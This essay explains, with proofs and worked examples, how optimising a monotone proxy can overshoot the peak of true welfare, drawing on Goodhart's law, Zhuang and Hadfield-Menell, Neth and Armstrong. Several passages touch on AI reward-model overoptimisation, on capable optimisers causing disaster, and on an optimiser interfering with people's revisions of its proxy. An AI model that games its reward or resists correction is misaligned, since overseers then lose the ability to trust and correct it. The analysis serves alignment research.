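# Can monotone proxy objectives miss interior optima of true welfare?

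## What the question asks, and the answer in one variable

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that people use to steer a system when what they actually want is hard or expensive to measure. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, gives everyday examples: test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare, and citation counts for good research. On many such measures, more always scores better, while the thing people care about improves up to some level and then gets worse. The question is whether a process that follows only the measure can miss that best level. For a single variable, a short proof shows that it can, and that it always does if the process runs to completion and the range of possible levels extends past the best one.

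Suppose a person who wants to be healthy carries a step counter. Health is the *true welfare*, written W, which is the quantity people want to be high but usually do not measure directly. The day's step count is the *proxy*, written P. An *optimiser* is any process that changes a system to raise a given score, such as a phone app that sets each day's goal a little above the last, a training algorithm, or a firm that tries to raise its sales figure. A proxy is *monotone* if it rises whenever the variable it measures rises, as a step count does with walking.

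Health doesn't always improve as the step count rises. Another thousand steps help someone who hardly walks, but they harm someone who already walks eight hours a day and gives up sleep to fit in a ninth. The best amount of walking is somewhere between these two and is an *interior optimum*, a point strictly between the limits of the feasible range where moving either way makes things worse. *Overshoot* occurs when the app pushes its user past that point because the count is still going up.

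Discussions of proxies usually start from Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which OpenAI repeats in a post on optimising hard-to-measure objectives. The original was narrower. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, had helped to estimate how much money the British public would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on credit, but it broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that similar relationships failed in most developed countries in 1972–74, and almost always failed worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He turned this into "a jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of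 Australia, which had invited him, credits his paper there with the first reference to the law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the 1975 sentence, which says that any pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone tries to use it to control events.

In Goodhart's case, banks changed their behaviour and an old relationship stopped holding. The one-variable problem can arise even if the step counter is perfectly accurate, nobody cheats, and the relation between walking and health doesn't change.

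### The proof

Let x be the variable that the optimiser controls, ranging from a to b inclusive. Let the proxy P be strictly increasing, so that a larger x always gives a larger P(x). Every other x in the range is less than b, so P(x) < P(b). The proxy therefore reaches its maximum only at b, and an optimiser that fully maximises P ends at b, whatever the shape of true welfare W.

Rescaling the proxy does not move its maximum. If g is any strictly increasing function and the optimiser maximises g(P(x)) instead, the maximum is still at b, because P(x) < P(b) implies g(P(x)) < g(P(b)). The same holds when the rescaling builds in diminishing returns. Taking the logarithm of a positive score makes the hundredth unit worth less than the first, but still worth something, so an optimiser with nothing to weigh against it will still collect it.

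Now suppose that W has its only maximum at a point x* below b. Then W(b) < W(x*), and the optimiser loses

W(x*) − W(b) > 0.

Neth calls this quantity the *ideal proxy loss*. It is the best attainable true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's optimum. He also defines an *actual proxy loss*, which compares the proxy's optimum with the starting point. The ideal loss can be positive while the actual loss is negative, which means people have missed the best outcome but are still better off than before.

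The proof assumes very little about W, which need not be smooth and may have several lesser peaks. But the proxy must keep rising, because a score that went flat at x* would rank every level above x* equally and give the optimiser no incentive to go past it. The range must also extend beyond x*, and the optimiser must reach the end of the range, or at least get well past the peak.

### A worked example

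Suppose true welfare is W(x) = 10x − x² for x from 0 to 10, and the proxy is P = x. Since W(x) = 25 − (x − 5)², welfare peaks at 25 when x = 5. The system starts at x = 2, where welfare is 16. As the optimiser raises x, the proxy rises steadily from 2 to 10, while welfare climbs to 25 at x = 5, falls back to 16 at x = 8, and reaches 0 at x = 10, the proxy's optimum. The ideal proxy loss is 25 − 0 = 25, and the actual loss is 16 − 0 = 16.

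The stretch from 5 to 10 is *overoptimisation*, where the proxy score still rises while true welfare falls. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the same word for language models when the true objective improves and then declines during training.

How much the miss costs depends heavily on where the range stops:

| Upper limit of x | Best attainable W | W at the proxy's optimum | Ideal proxy loss | Change from the start at x = 2 |
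|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 | +8 |
| 6 | 25 | 24 | 1 | +8 |
| 8 | 25 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 25 | 0 | 25 | −16 |

When the limit is 4, the proxy and welfare are highest at the same level, so the optimiser does what people would want. When the limit is 6, it overshoots, but the loss is only 1. Welfare is 24 in both cases, but only the limit of 6 counts as a miss, because 25 was within reach there. For any limit b above 5, the loss is (b − 5)², so doubling the overshoot quadruples the loss. The loss from a miss is small close to a smooth peak, which is one reason someone can accept the proof and still doubt that it matters much in a given case.

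### Why proxy readings cannot reveal the peak

At x = 5 the slope of welfare, 10 − 2x, is zero. The slope of the proxy P is 1 at every x, so an optimiser that follows it passes 5 just as it passes 4 or 6.

Measuring the proxy more accurately would not help. Suppose the proxy is P = x in two possible worlds. In the first, W = x, so welfare rises all the way to the best level, x = 10. In the second, W = 10x − x², so welfare peaks at x = 5. Any given path the optimiser takes produces the same proxy readings in both worlds, so a stopping rule that uses only those readings stops at the same level in both and cannot be right in both. Stopping at s loses 10 − s in the first world and (s − 5)² in the second. The larger of these two losses is smallest when s is about 6.8, where both are about 3.2.

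Telling the two worlds apart requires information from outside the proxy, either occasional direct measurements of welfare or prior knowledge of how welfare responds to x. OpenAI's post makes this point in practical terms, saying that a team optimising a proxy must keep track of how well the true objective is doing. This is difficult because, as Neth points out, welfare may depend on things nobody can measure, the harm may arrive late, and a fall in welfare may have an unrelated cause, such as a natural disaster.

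A good track record is weak protection too. Suppose people chose the proxy after looking at cases spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 4. In the curved world, the correlation between x and W is about 0.99 over those cases but exactly zero over the whole range from 0 to 10. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the general rule that a positive correlation in some reference set of cases does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. *Embedded Agency* calls this mechanism "extremal Goodhart", in which optimisation carries a system out of the range where the correlation held. Careful measurement of welfare would have given some warning, because each extra unit of x adds less welfare than the one before (9, then 7, 5 and 3). Neither the correlation coefficient nor the proxy readings show this decline.

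### Two senses of "interior"

Welfare can peak between the limits for two quite different reasons, and the literature on proxies mostly concerns one of them.

Some variables are harmful in excess, such as the salt in soup or the dose of a medicine. Increasing such a variable past x* lowers welfare even if everything else stays the same.

In other cases, welfare always rises with each feature, but the features compete for limited time, money or material. In the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), utility strictly increases in each attribute of the world, but a resource constraint stops anyone from having all of them at once. The *frontier* is the set of feasible states in which no feature can rise without another falling. The best state lies on the frontier between its ends, which is all "interior" means here.

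The essay *Constructing Goodhart* illustrates this with the story of Soviet nail factories. In the story, planners judged the factories by the number of nails they made, so the factories made vast numbers of tiny, useless ones. More nails are good, and so are nails of a useful size, but using a smaller mould increases the number of nails while reducing their size.

Substituting the constraint into the welfare function turns the trade-off into a one-variable problem. Let welfare be W = xy, and let the two features share ten units of some resource, so that x + y = 10. For any fixed positive y, more x is always better. But on the frontier y is not fixed; it equals 10 − x. Put that in and

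W = x(10 − x) = 10x − x²,

which is the function of the worked example. An optimiser with P = x now has a *subset proxy*, one that depends on only some of the features that true welfare depends on. It puts all ten units into x, leaves nothing for y, and brings welfare to zero.

The same step works for any smooth frontier. Write the frontier as y = h(x), where h falls as x rises, and let V(x) = W(x, h(x)) be welfare along it. Then

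V′(x) = ∂W/∂x + (∂W/∂y) · h′(x).

The first term is the positive direct benefit of more x, and the second is the negative effect of having less y. V can peak where the two cancel, even though W never falls as x rises with y held fixed.

The size of the loss depends on how well one feature makes up for another. A reader's comment under *Constructing Goodhart* proposes W = x + y on the curve x² + y² = 2. Welfare along the curve is x + √(2 − x²), which peaks at 2 when x = 1 and falls only to about 1.41 when x is as large as possible. With W = xy, maximizing x reduced welfare to zero. Some trade-offs produce no interior peak. Neth gives a case with W = x + 2y and x + y at most 5, where the proxy is y. Welfare on the frontier is 5 + y, which increases with y, so the same state maximizes both the proxy and welfare.

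The substitution is valid only once the resource is fully in use. In the earlier example, where W = xy with ten units, suppose x = 2 and y = 3, so five units are idle. The optimiser can raise x to 7 without reducing y, which raises welfare from 6 to 21, so the proxy can seem reliable during this phase. After that, each further unit of x takes a unit from y, and welfare falls to zero at x = 10. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* describes this geometrically. Away from the constraints, a step that raises the proxy also raises the true reward, provided that the two point in similar enough directions.

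The difference between the two cases matters to anyone who wants to aim directly at the best level. With R units of the resource instead of ten, welfare along the frontier is Rx − x² and peaks at x = R/2, so doubling the resource from ten units to twenty moves the best x from 5 to 10. Doubling a hospital's budget, by contrast, does not change the right dose of a medicine. Walking combines both cases, since too much wears out the joints and also takes up hours needed for sleep.

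### What remains in dispute

It is settled that a monotone proxy can miss an interior optimum. People still disagree about how often this happens, how much welfare is lost, and how avoidable it is.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are the main source for the view that monotone proxies usually miss interior optima. They give conditions under which optimising any fixed proxy that omits part of what people value eventually makes them worse off. *Constructing Goodhart*, however, points out that if a proxy is the true objective plus random error, optimising it harder still helps on average under a wide variety of assumptions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also warns against concluding that every proxy becomes harmful. Control engineers analyse the problem as a feedback loop, where the level at which a system settles depends on what its sensors measure. Others would replace more-is-better scores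 with a *set point*, a target level that the system tries to hold, with deviation in either direction counting as worse. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) formalises such an objective for an agent that tries to keep its internal state close to an ideal one, much as an animal eats to reduce hunger.

These views disagree on three points that evidence could help settle. The first is whether records of what people use, and how much, show where their welfare peaks. The second is whether a reward model, a model trained on human judgements to score outputs, learns that there can be too much of something. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) raises the possibility that such a model learns only that longer answers score higher. The third is whether optimisers in practice go far enough to pass the peak, and whether anyone can stop them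 in time. On this point, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives some reason for hope. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently constrained optimiser improves on the status quo, whereas a highly capable one would cause disaster. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives less reason for hope. It draws on results in which the outcome depends on how often the proxy is wrong by a very large amount, and in the worst of those cases further optimisation lowers the score on the true goal.

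## The case that a monotone proxy usually misses the optimum

The one-variable proof assumes that welfare peaks inside the range. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell try to show why it normally would. In their model, every feature is good, but the features compete for limited resources. If the proxy leaves some features out, full optimisation pushes those to their lowest possible level. With one more condition, the result can be arbitrarily bad.

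### The model

A state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each feature that people care about.

- Each feature i has a floor bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.
- A cost function C decides what is feasible: people can have a state only if C(s) ≤ 0. C is continuous and strictly increasing in every feature, so more of anything uses up some of a common budget.
- True welfare W is also continuous and strictly increasing in every feature.
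- The proxy P is continuous and strictly increasing too, but it depends on only J of the L features, with J smaller than L. The others are the *unmentioned* features.

In the model, the optimiser starts from some feasible state and moves through other feasible states, by any route, until P is as high as the constraints allow.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

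The best feasible state has 5 of each feature, for a welfare of 20. The proxy's optimum has about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being, for a welfare of about 14.1. If the system starts with 3 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and well-being, welfare starts at 18, and fully optimising the proxy lowers it by almost 4. In the simulation that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot, welfare rises, levels off and then drops, and they find the same pattern whichever features the designers choose.

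### Why the unmentioned features fall to their floors

Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles at a state s\*, every feature the proxy leaves out has its minimum value there. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose some unmentioned feature k is still above its floor at s\*.
2. Lower k by a small amount ε, small enough to stay above the floor. The proxy doesn't depend on k, so P stays the same. The cost falls, because C is strictly increasing, so there is now some slack in the budget.
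3. Spend the slack on a feature j that the proxy does depend on. C is continuous, so there is some small δ by which j can rise without breaking the budget.
4. The new state is feasible and has a higher P than s\*. So s\* was not the proxy's optimum, and the optimiser would not have settled there.

The third step makes the important assumption that the optimiser can use whatever resources it saves on one feature to increase another. If resources saved on community well-being could not be used to raise ad revenue, the optimiser would gain nothing by reducing community well-being.

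The proof doesn't use the assumption that welfare rises with every feature, so, as Neth points out, the theorem also covers a proxy that people chose only because it tends to correlate with what they want. If they care about x alone and measure y because the two are correlated, maximising y still drives x to its floor. But the theorem describes only where the process ends. Neth notes that any claim about how quickly the damage occurs would need further assumptions about the path the process takes.

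The theorem also doesn't establish that the end state is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the result "may not even be suboptimal", since the best state might also have the unmentioned features at their lowest values. The rest of the debate is about what to add to the theorem to rule that out.

### A worked example with two features

Neth's example has two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. Welfare is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and a state is feasible if

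2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

Each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the last. The best state splits the budget of 20 evenly, so 2ˣ = 2ʸ = 10, which gives x = y ≈ 3.32 and a welfare of about 6.64. Suppose beauty (y) is hard to measure and the proxy is x alone. The optimiser cuts y to zero, which still costs 2⁰ = 1, and spends the other 19 on x. It ends at about (4.25, 0), where welfare is about 4.25, so the ideal proxy loss is about 6.64 − 4.25 ≈ 2.4.

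Whether anyone ends up worse off than before depends on the starting point. The table assumes the optimiser cuts y only when it can't raise x any other way.

| Start (x, y) | Welfare at the start | Highest welfare on the way | Welfare at the end | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 5.17 | 4.25 | +2.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 | +0.25 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
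| (2, 4) | 6 | 6.64 | 4.25 | −1.75 |

Starting from (2, 2), the optimiser ends with slightly higher welfare than it began with, but it loses most of what it gained along the way. It first raises x from 2 to 4 without reducing y, and welfare goes from 4 to 6. This uses up the budget, so to get the last quarter of a unit of x, the optimiser gives up both remaining units of y. At (4, 2) the exchange rate is four units of y for one of x, and by the time y reaches zero it is nineteen to one. The optimiser keeps trading because the proxy gives y no weight, whereas a person who valued the two equally would have refused long before.

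### Why the proxy looks good at first

If every increase in x reduced y, few people would have chosen x as a proxy. One commenter under *Constructing Goodhart* makes this point about the example on the curve x² + y² = 2, where every available state lies on the frontier. People come to trust the proxy inside the frontier, where x can still increase without reducing y and anyone who tests the proxy will find that it works.

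The post argues that real systems mostly start on the frontier. A nail factory that began with a mould of random size would be as likely to have one too big as too small, and if it made giant useless nails, a smaller mould would give more nails and better ones. Real factories are past that stage, because everybody agrees to a change that improves one measure of performance and harms none, and it soon happens. The remaining changes involve trade-offs, such as the number of nails against their size. The sales and quality departments argue about those and compromise, so the factory ends up on the frontier but probably not at its best point.

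In Neth's example, starting on the frontier makes a loss much more likely. Every frontier point except the two corners has welfare above 4.25, so a system that starts at any of these points ends up worse off if the optimiser runs to completion. If starting points were spread evenly over the whole feasible region, only about 42 percent would end in a loss.

Even when a system starts on the frontier, raising the proxy may help at first. A factory with a culture of needless perfectionism makes too few nails, so pushing for a higher count helps until the count passes the best level. In the table, welfare from the start at (2, 4) likewise rises from 6 to 6.64 before it falls. The expectation that most systems start on the frontier rests on the post's argument about how businesses work, not on data. It seems plausible for a factory with competent managers, but less so for a new system that nobody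 has tuned.

The post also explains why the same proxy can be safe for one decision and harmful for another. Managers can safely use the nail count to decide how many machines to buy, because the number of machines affects the value of the factory's output only through the number of nails. The same count misleads them when they choose a mould, because the mould also changes the size of the nails.

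### How bad it can get: the Compactness condition

To show that the end state is bad, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. It requires that, for every welfare level u, the set of states that satisfy the budget and have welfare of at least u is closed and bounded. Roughly, someone who keeps changing the world in any one direction must eventually either break the budget or push welfare below u. The set is defined using the budget but not the floors.

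Neth's example satisfies this condition. The budget keeps both x and y below about 4.32, so neither can fall below u − 4.32 while x + y stays above u. The condition fails in the previous section's case where the proxy y did no harm, with W = x + 2y and x + y at most 5. There a person can keep lowering x forever without reducing welfare by adding half as much y.

If Compactness holds, the theorem guarantees that for any proxy that leaves something out, any feature k it omits and any welfare level u, there is a threshold for k's floor. When the floor is below that threshold, fully optimising the proxy brings welfare down to u or lower. Conversely, if Compactness fails, the guarantee fails for some proxy and some route.

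The proof of the main direction starts from the state m that has the highest proxy score among all feasible states with a welfare of at least u. Such a state exists because a continuous function always has a maximum on a closed and bounded set. If the floor of the unmentioned feature k is low enough to leave room, lowering k a little from its level in m frees resources to raise a feature in the proxy. The new state has a higher proxy score than m, so by the choice of m its welfare must be below u. An optimiser that keeps raising the proxy eventually passes m's score, and welfare is below u from then on.

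In the two-feature example, lowering the floor on y to −10 makes the optimiser end at x ≈ 4.32 and y = −10, where welfare is about −5.7. Each further unit drop in the floor lowers the final welfare by another unit, while x barely increases.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe what sort of world satisfies the condition. They define the *sensitivity* of a feature as

(∂W/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the welfare gained per unit of budget spent on feature i. It falls when people care less about each extra unit, or when each extra unit costs more. Compactness holds if every feature's sensitivity never rises as the feature grows and tends towards zero, if welfare and cost are both sums of separate terms for each feature, and if the marginal cost of every feature stays above some positive minimum. Diminishing returns of this kind are common, which is a large part of the case that the problem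 is a common one.

Neth has two objections to Compactness, which pull in opposite directions.

The first is that the condition is too weak to show that anyone is harmed. The theorem needs a sufficiently low floor, and real floors may not be that low. Compactness holds in the two-feature example, yet the start at (2, 2) ends in a small gain because y stops at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state this requirement when they discuss the theorem, but their introduction claims more than the theorem supports when it says that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off, from any starting state. In their own recommender example, welfare at the proxy's optimum is 14.1 however low the floor is. Squares are never negative, so pushing diversity below zero would use up budget rather than release it, and the proxy's optimum never has diversity below zero.

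The second objection is that Compactness is too strong, because it excludes every welfare function that has a lower limit. If welfare can never fall below some level u, the set in the definition contains every state that satisfies the budget, and that set is unbounded because it extends downward forever. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states in the same order, so the best state is still (3.32, 3.32). The proxy still takes the optimiser to the corner, so the same mistake happens even though Compactness fails. Neth adds that welfare functions without limits cause trouble for decisions under uncertainty, which gives independent reasons to avoid them.

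### Neth's two Balance conditions

In place of Compactness, Neth proposes two conditions that deal directly with what the unmentioned features contribute.

*Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state that maximizes welfare has at least one unmentioned feature above its floor. By the first theorem, the proxy's optimum has every unmentioned feature at its floor. So when Minimal Balance holds, the proxy's optimum does not maximize welfare, and the ideal proxy loss is positive.

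*Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned feature starts above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting point. Optimising the proxy takes that feature to its floor, so people end up worse off than if they had done nothing, and the actual proxy loss is also positive. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, but not the other way round.

The two-feature example shows that Minimal Balance can hold when Actual Balance fails. Minimal Balance holds because the best state has y ≈ 3.32. With y at zero, welfare can be at most 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for the start at (3, 3), where welfare is 6, but fails for the start at (2, 2), where welfare is 4.

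Actual Balance and Minimal Balance also require less precise facts about value than Compactness does. Compactness can hold for one welfare function and fail for another that ranks every state in the same order, as the bounded version of x + y shows. Actual Balance depends only on the ranking, and Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best. A sceptic who doubts that anyone can put numbers on how good the world is could still accept either condition. However, neither condition determines how large the loss is. In the bounded version of the example, welfare falls only from about 0.999 to 0.986.

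Neth argues that the world probably satisfies these conditions, though he does not prove it. For Minimal Balance, he imagines the features as people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy represents only some of them, and it would be odd if the best settlement gave all the others nothing. For Actual Balance, he gives the example of a university department that counts publications. Its research might improve if it published many more papers, each slightly less significant. But if the significance of each paper fell to the minimum, no number of papers would make up for it.

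Minimal Balance can fail when an unmentioned feature costs too much for what it contributes. Neth gives a variant of the example in which x costs eight times as much as before and y counts double. The best state in this variant has no x, so a proxy that ignores x does not miss the optimum. Compactness holds in this variant, so it does not imply Minimal Balance.

Minimal Balance is close to a restatement of the conclusion. Given the first theorem, it amounts to the claim that the best state contains some of what the proxy doesn't measure. It is still useful because it turns a mathematical question into one people can discuss case by case. The claim is easy to believe for research quality or community well-being, but it may be false for a proxy that leaves out only minor features. How often a monotone proxy misses the optimum therefore depends on how often people leave out something that matters.

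### Proxies that are almost right

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how much better a proxy would have to be to avoid this problem. In its set-up, researchers train an AI system and can guarantee that its value function is close to the human one in some defined sense. The system then optimises the world with ever greater power. A value function is *catastrophic* if, as that power grows without limit, the expected human value of the outcome falls to the lowest level possible, whatever the starting point and the method of optimisation. The paper tests whether any of three versions of the guarantee excludes all such functions.

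In the first version, the world has a finite number of states, both value functions run from 0 to 1, and the guarantee limits the share of states on which they differ. If people rate no state as a perfect 1, a catastrophic function can satisfy the guarantee as soon as it allows a single error. For example, suppose a railway junction has two switches, with four possible settings. People rate three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth 0 because it makes two trains collide. A system that agrees on the first three but rates the collision 1 is right about three quarters of the states and will cause the crash. Twenty switches would give more than a million settings, and one error among them would still be enough to cause a crash. If people rate some states as perfect, the guarantee can allow more errors and still rule out catastrophe, because a catastrophic function would also have to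 be wrong about all of those states.

The second version has a continuous world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The guarantee is that, for a randomly sampled state, the two functions differ by more than α with a probability below β. Cross and colleagues prove that, for any α and β above zero, a catastrophic function can satisfy this guarantee. They take the human value function, find a state that people value least, and add a narrow spike there that reaches the top of the scale. If the spike is narrow enough, random sampling almost never lands on it, but a powerful optimiser ends up there.

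Neither of these constructions is a monotone proxy. A score with a hidden spike at the worst state fails differently from a step count that keeps rising. The two results show that a proxy's agreement with true welfare on nearly all states offers little protection against a strong enough optimiser. According to *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a highly capable optimiser causes disaster, doing worse than an agent that knew nothing about people's goals, unless specifying the proxy takes an astronomical number of bits.

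The third version is closer to the present question because the system's value function depends on every feature that people care about and increases with each of them. This monotone proxy can differ from true welfare only in how it trades one feature against another. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the feasible set is bounded, maximizing some proxy of this kind brings welfare down to a level η or lower if and only if some point on the frontier has a welfare of η or lower. In other words, for any point on the frontier, however bad, some increasing function of all the features has its maximum there. In their example, a restaurant's AI manager values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but might still give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

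In Neth's two-feature example, the welfare lost depends on how badly the proxy misweights the features. A proxy of 20x + y depends on both features, yet it has the same optimum as x alone, the corner at (4.25, 0). A proxy of 2x + y, which overrates x by a factor of two, has its optimum at about (3.74, 2.74), where welfare is 6.47, only 0.17 below the best. A monotone proxy that includes every feature with roughly the right weights still misses the peak, but in this example the loss is small.

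Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. They call the spike construction unnatural and expect that most natural proxies under a strong guarantee would match human values well. Estimating that probability would require knowing which functions training tends to produce, which their model does not include.

### Two remedies and what they require

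Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two remedies. For both, they assume Compactness, smooth functions, welfare with non-increasing returns (W is concave) and marginal costs that do not fall as features rise (C is convex).

The first remedy is to limit the optimiser's impact. It must keep every unmentioned feature at its starting value, and the proxy is true welfare with those features held fixed. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in welfare, since nothing else changes. From (3, 3) in the two-feature example, the optimiser would hold y at 3 and raise x to 3.58, for a welfare of 6.58, very close to the best possible. From (2, 2) it would stop at (4, 2) with a welfare of 6. But the optimiser has to leave alone a large set of features that nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do reliably.

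The second remedy is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. People look at the state of the world and then either switch the optimiser off or give it a new proxy. This alone guarantees nothing. In the worst case, the optimiser destroys a huge amount of an unmentioned feature between checks for a tiny gain in a measured one, and the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* optimiser, one that does not waste resources. The supplement to their paper, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), explains that such an optimiser may lower unmentioned features as a side effect of raising the proxy, but not needlessly, and that it puts all the resources it frees into the features in the proxy.

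With that assumption, people should build the proxy from the J features with the highest current sensitivity, meaning those where a unit of budget adds the most welfare. Near the current state, any gain in the proxy then increases welfare. When the state has moved too far for this to hold, they choose the features again. At (2, 4) in the two-feature example, a unit of budget spent on x adds four times as much welfare as one spent on y, so the proxy should be x. The optimiser then shifts resources from y to x until the two sensitivities are equal, at (3.32, 3.32). It should stop there, whereas with a fixed proxy it would continue to the corner.

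With more features, the process may stop before reaching the best state, because the guarantee ends once the J + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, and the rest may still differ. The optimiser must also move slowly relative to how often people check on it and must not interfere with the revisions.

Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the proxy contains the most and least sensitive features, and the optimiser holds the others fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the true optimum. In the recommender, the optimiser would repeatedly move resources from the highest feature to the lowest until all four equal 5.

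Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the information that the combined remedy requires. Any feature may have to enter the proxy, so people must be able to measure all of them. They must also know the sensitivities, meaning how welfare responds to each feature in each state. The optimiser must hold the remaining features constant, which is hard if nobody can measure them. The proof also relies on Compactness, so the problems with Compactness apply here too.

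He suggests a less demanding version, in which people need to know only whether welfare is rising or falling. They pick the best proxy they can think of, stop optimizing it when welfare starts to fall, and then look for a better one. This may never reach the best state, and it doesn't guarantee any improvement, because optimizing a badly chosen proxy can reduce welfare from the first step.

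## The case that monotone proxies often do no harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that fully optimising a proxy drives every feature it omits to its minimum. This hurts people only if the feature was worth keeping above that minimum, and only if the optimiser can and does push it that low. A defender of monotone proxies can accept the theorem and reply that these conditions often fail.

### When the neglected feature belongs at its floor

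In Neth's example of a harmless proxy, welfare is x + 2y and the proxy is y. The two features share a budget of x + y ≤ 5, and neither can fall below zero. Suppose the system starts at (3, 1), where welfare is 5. One unit of the budget is unused, so the optimiser first raises y to 2, which raises welfare to 7. Each further unit of y then takes one unit from x, for a net welfare gain of 1. After three such steps the system reaches (0, 5), where welfare is 10. No feasible state is better, since welfare equals (x + y) + y and neither x + y nor y can exceed 5. The neglected feature, x, ends at its minimum, as the theorem predicts, but maximising welfare directly would put it there too.

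If people had chosen x as the proxy, the optimiser would have ended at (5, 0) with a welfare of 5, half the maximum. Each proxy is monotone and omits one feature. The outcomes differ because the sensitivities (the welfare gained per unit of budget) are 2 for y and 1 for x in every state.

With one measured and one neglected feature, the neglected one belongs at its floor if, at the proxy's optimum, a unit of budget still does at least as much good spent on the measured feature as on the neglected one. If welfare has constant or diminishing returns and marginal costs never fall, this comparison is enough to determine whether any other split of the budget would do better.

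The variant in which x costs eight times as much and y counts double narrowly passes this test. At the proxy's optimum, x takes up 8 of the 20 units of budget even at zero, and y takes the other 12. Costs in this example double with each unit of a feature, so a feature's marginal cost is proportional to the amount already spent on it. Another unit of budget therefore adds welfare in proportion to 2/12 if spent on y and 1/8 if spent on x. If x cost only four times as much as in the original example, these figures would be 2/16 and 1/4, and the proxy would miss the welfare optimum. The loss would be small, though, because welfare would be 8 at the proxy's optimum and about 8.2 at best.

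To apply the test, people need to know how valuable the neglected feature would be when almost none of it is left, which they have seldom seen. Features usually become more valuable as they become scarce. The test is easiest to trust when the neglected feature is minor or takes a lot of resources to provide, like an ambulance's shine when the proxy is how fast it arrives.

### The reverse Goodhart problem

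*The reverse Goodhart problem*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, separates two claims that people often confuse. The first, that maximising a proxy does less for true welfare than maximising welfare itself, is true by definition. The second is that, as optimisation continues, welfare grows more slowly than the proxy and eventually falls. Armstrong argues that nothing about proxies in general makes the second claim true.

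His argument uses a mirror image. Take a proxy P and a welfare function W that fails in the usual way, and define another welfare function

W′ = 2P − W.

W′ equals P wherever W does, and exceeds P by the same amount wherever W falls short of it. For example, if P = 10x and W = 10x − x², then W′ = 10x + x². At x = 0.5, P is 5, W is 4.75 and W′ is 5.25, and a rough measurement could not separate them. At x = 10, P is 100, W is 0 and W′ is 200. Maximising P therefore leaves someone with no welfare if their true welfare is W, but with twice what the proxy shows if it is W′. Armstrong concludes that anyone who expects the loss must be relying on something they know about human values.

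He also looks for less contrived cases, such as a person who cares about average welfare but maximises the welfare of the worst-off. His case of a proxy equal to the logarithm of true welfare is less convincing because, as a reader points out, maximising a quantity and maximising its logarithm lead to the same actions when outcomes are certain. The same reader offers W = x² + y with x as the proxy. With ten units to divide between x and y, welfare is 10 if they all go to y and 100 if they all go to x, and the more x there is, the less it matters that the proxy omits y. Skill at a game can work like this if an expert strategy eventually makes the beginner's strategy irrelevant.

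Several readers reply that W′ is a cheat, because Armstrong built it out of the proxy. In practice, people start with a goal and then look for something measurable that has correlated with it in the past. One reader compares W′ to drawing the bullseye after the shot. In the reader's example, a marksman aims one inch to the right of the true centre. As a shot moves in from the far left, it gets closer to both points until it reaches the centre, then moves away from the centre over the last inch. Better aim can therefore move the shot at most one inch past the centre, which may be good enough. Disaster comes from forgetting a whole dimension, as if the marksman carefully set the bullet's direction but not where it should stop. A monotone proxy is more like that bullet than the misplaced aim, because it has no stopping point.

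Armstrong answers that W and W′ are almost equally hard to define, since each can be written in terms of the other and P, so complexity cannot explain why people expect W. Another reader thinks people expect W from experience, because Goodhart saw measures diverge from their purposes in many fields, always for the worse.

The most useful reply restates the law as a default. A strong optimiser takes the world far outside familiar conditions, and a correlation observed within those conditions is not in itself a reason to expect one beyond them. Without some further reason, people should expect the link to break. The reply then goes through cases:

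- Nobody has such a reason for GDP and human flourishing, so the default applies.
- An object's mass and its number of protons and neutrons stay linked under very strong optimisation, because the link comes from physics. It would break only if someone made a black hole.
- If the welfare of the worst-off person grows without limit, average welfare must do so too, which is at least a reason to question the default.

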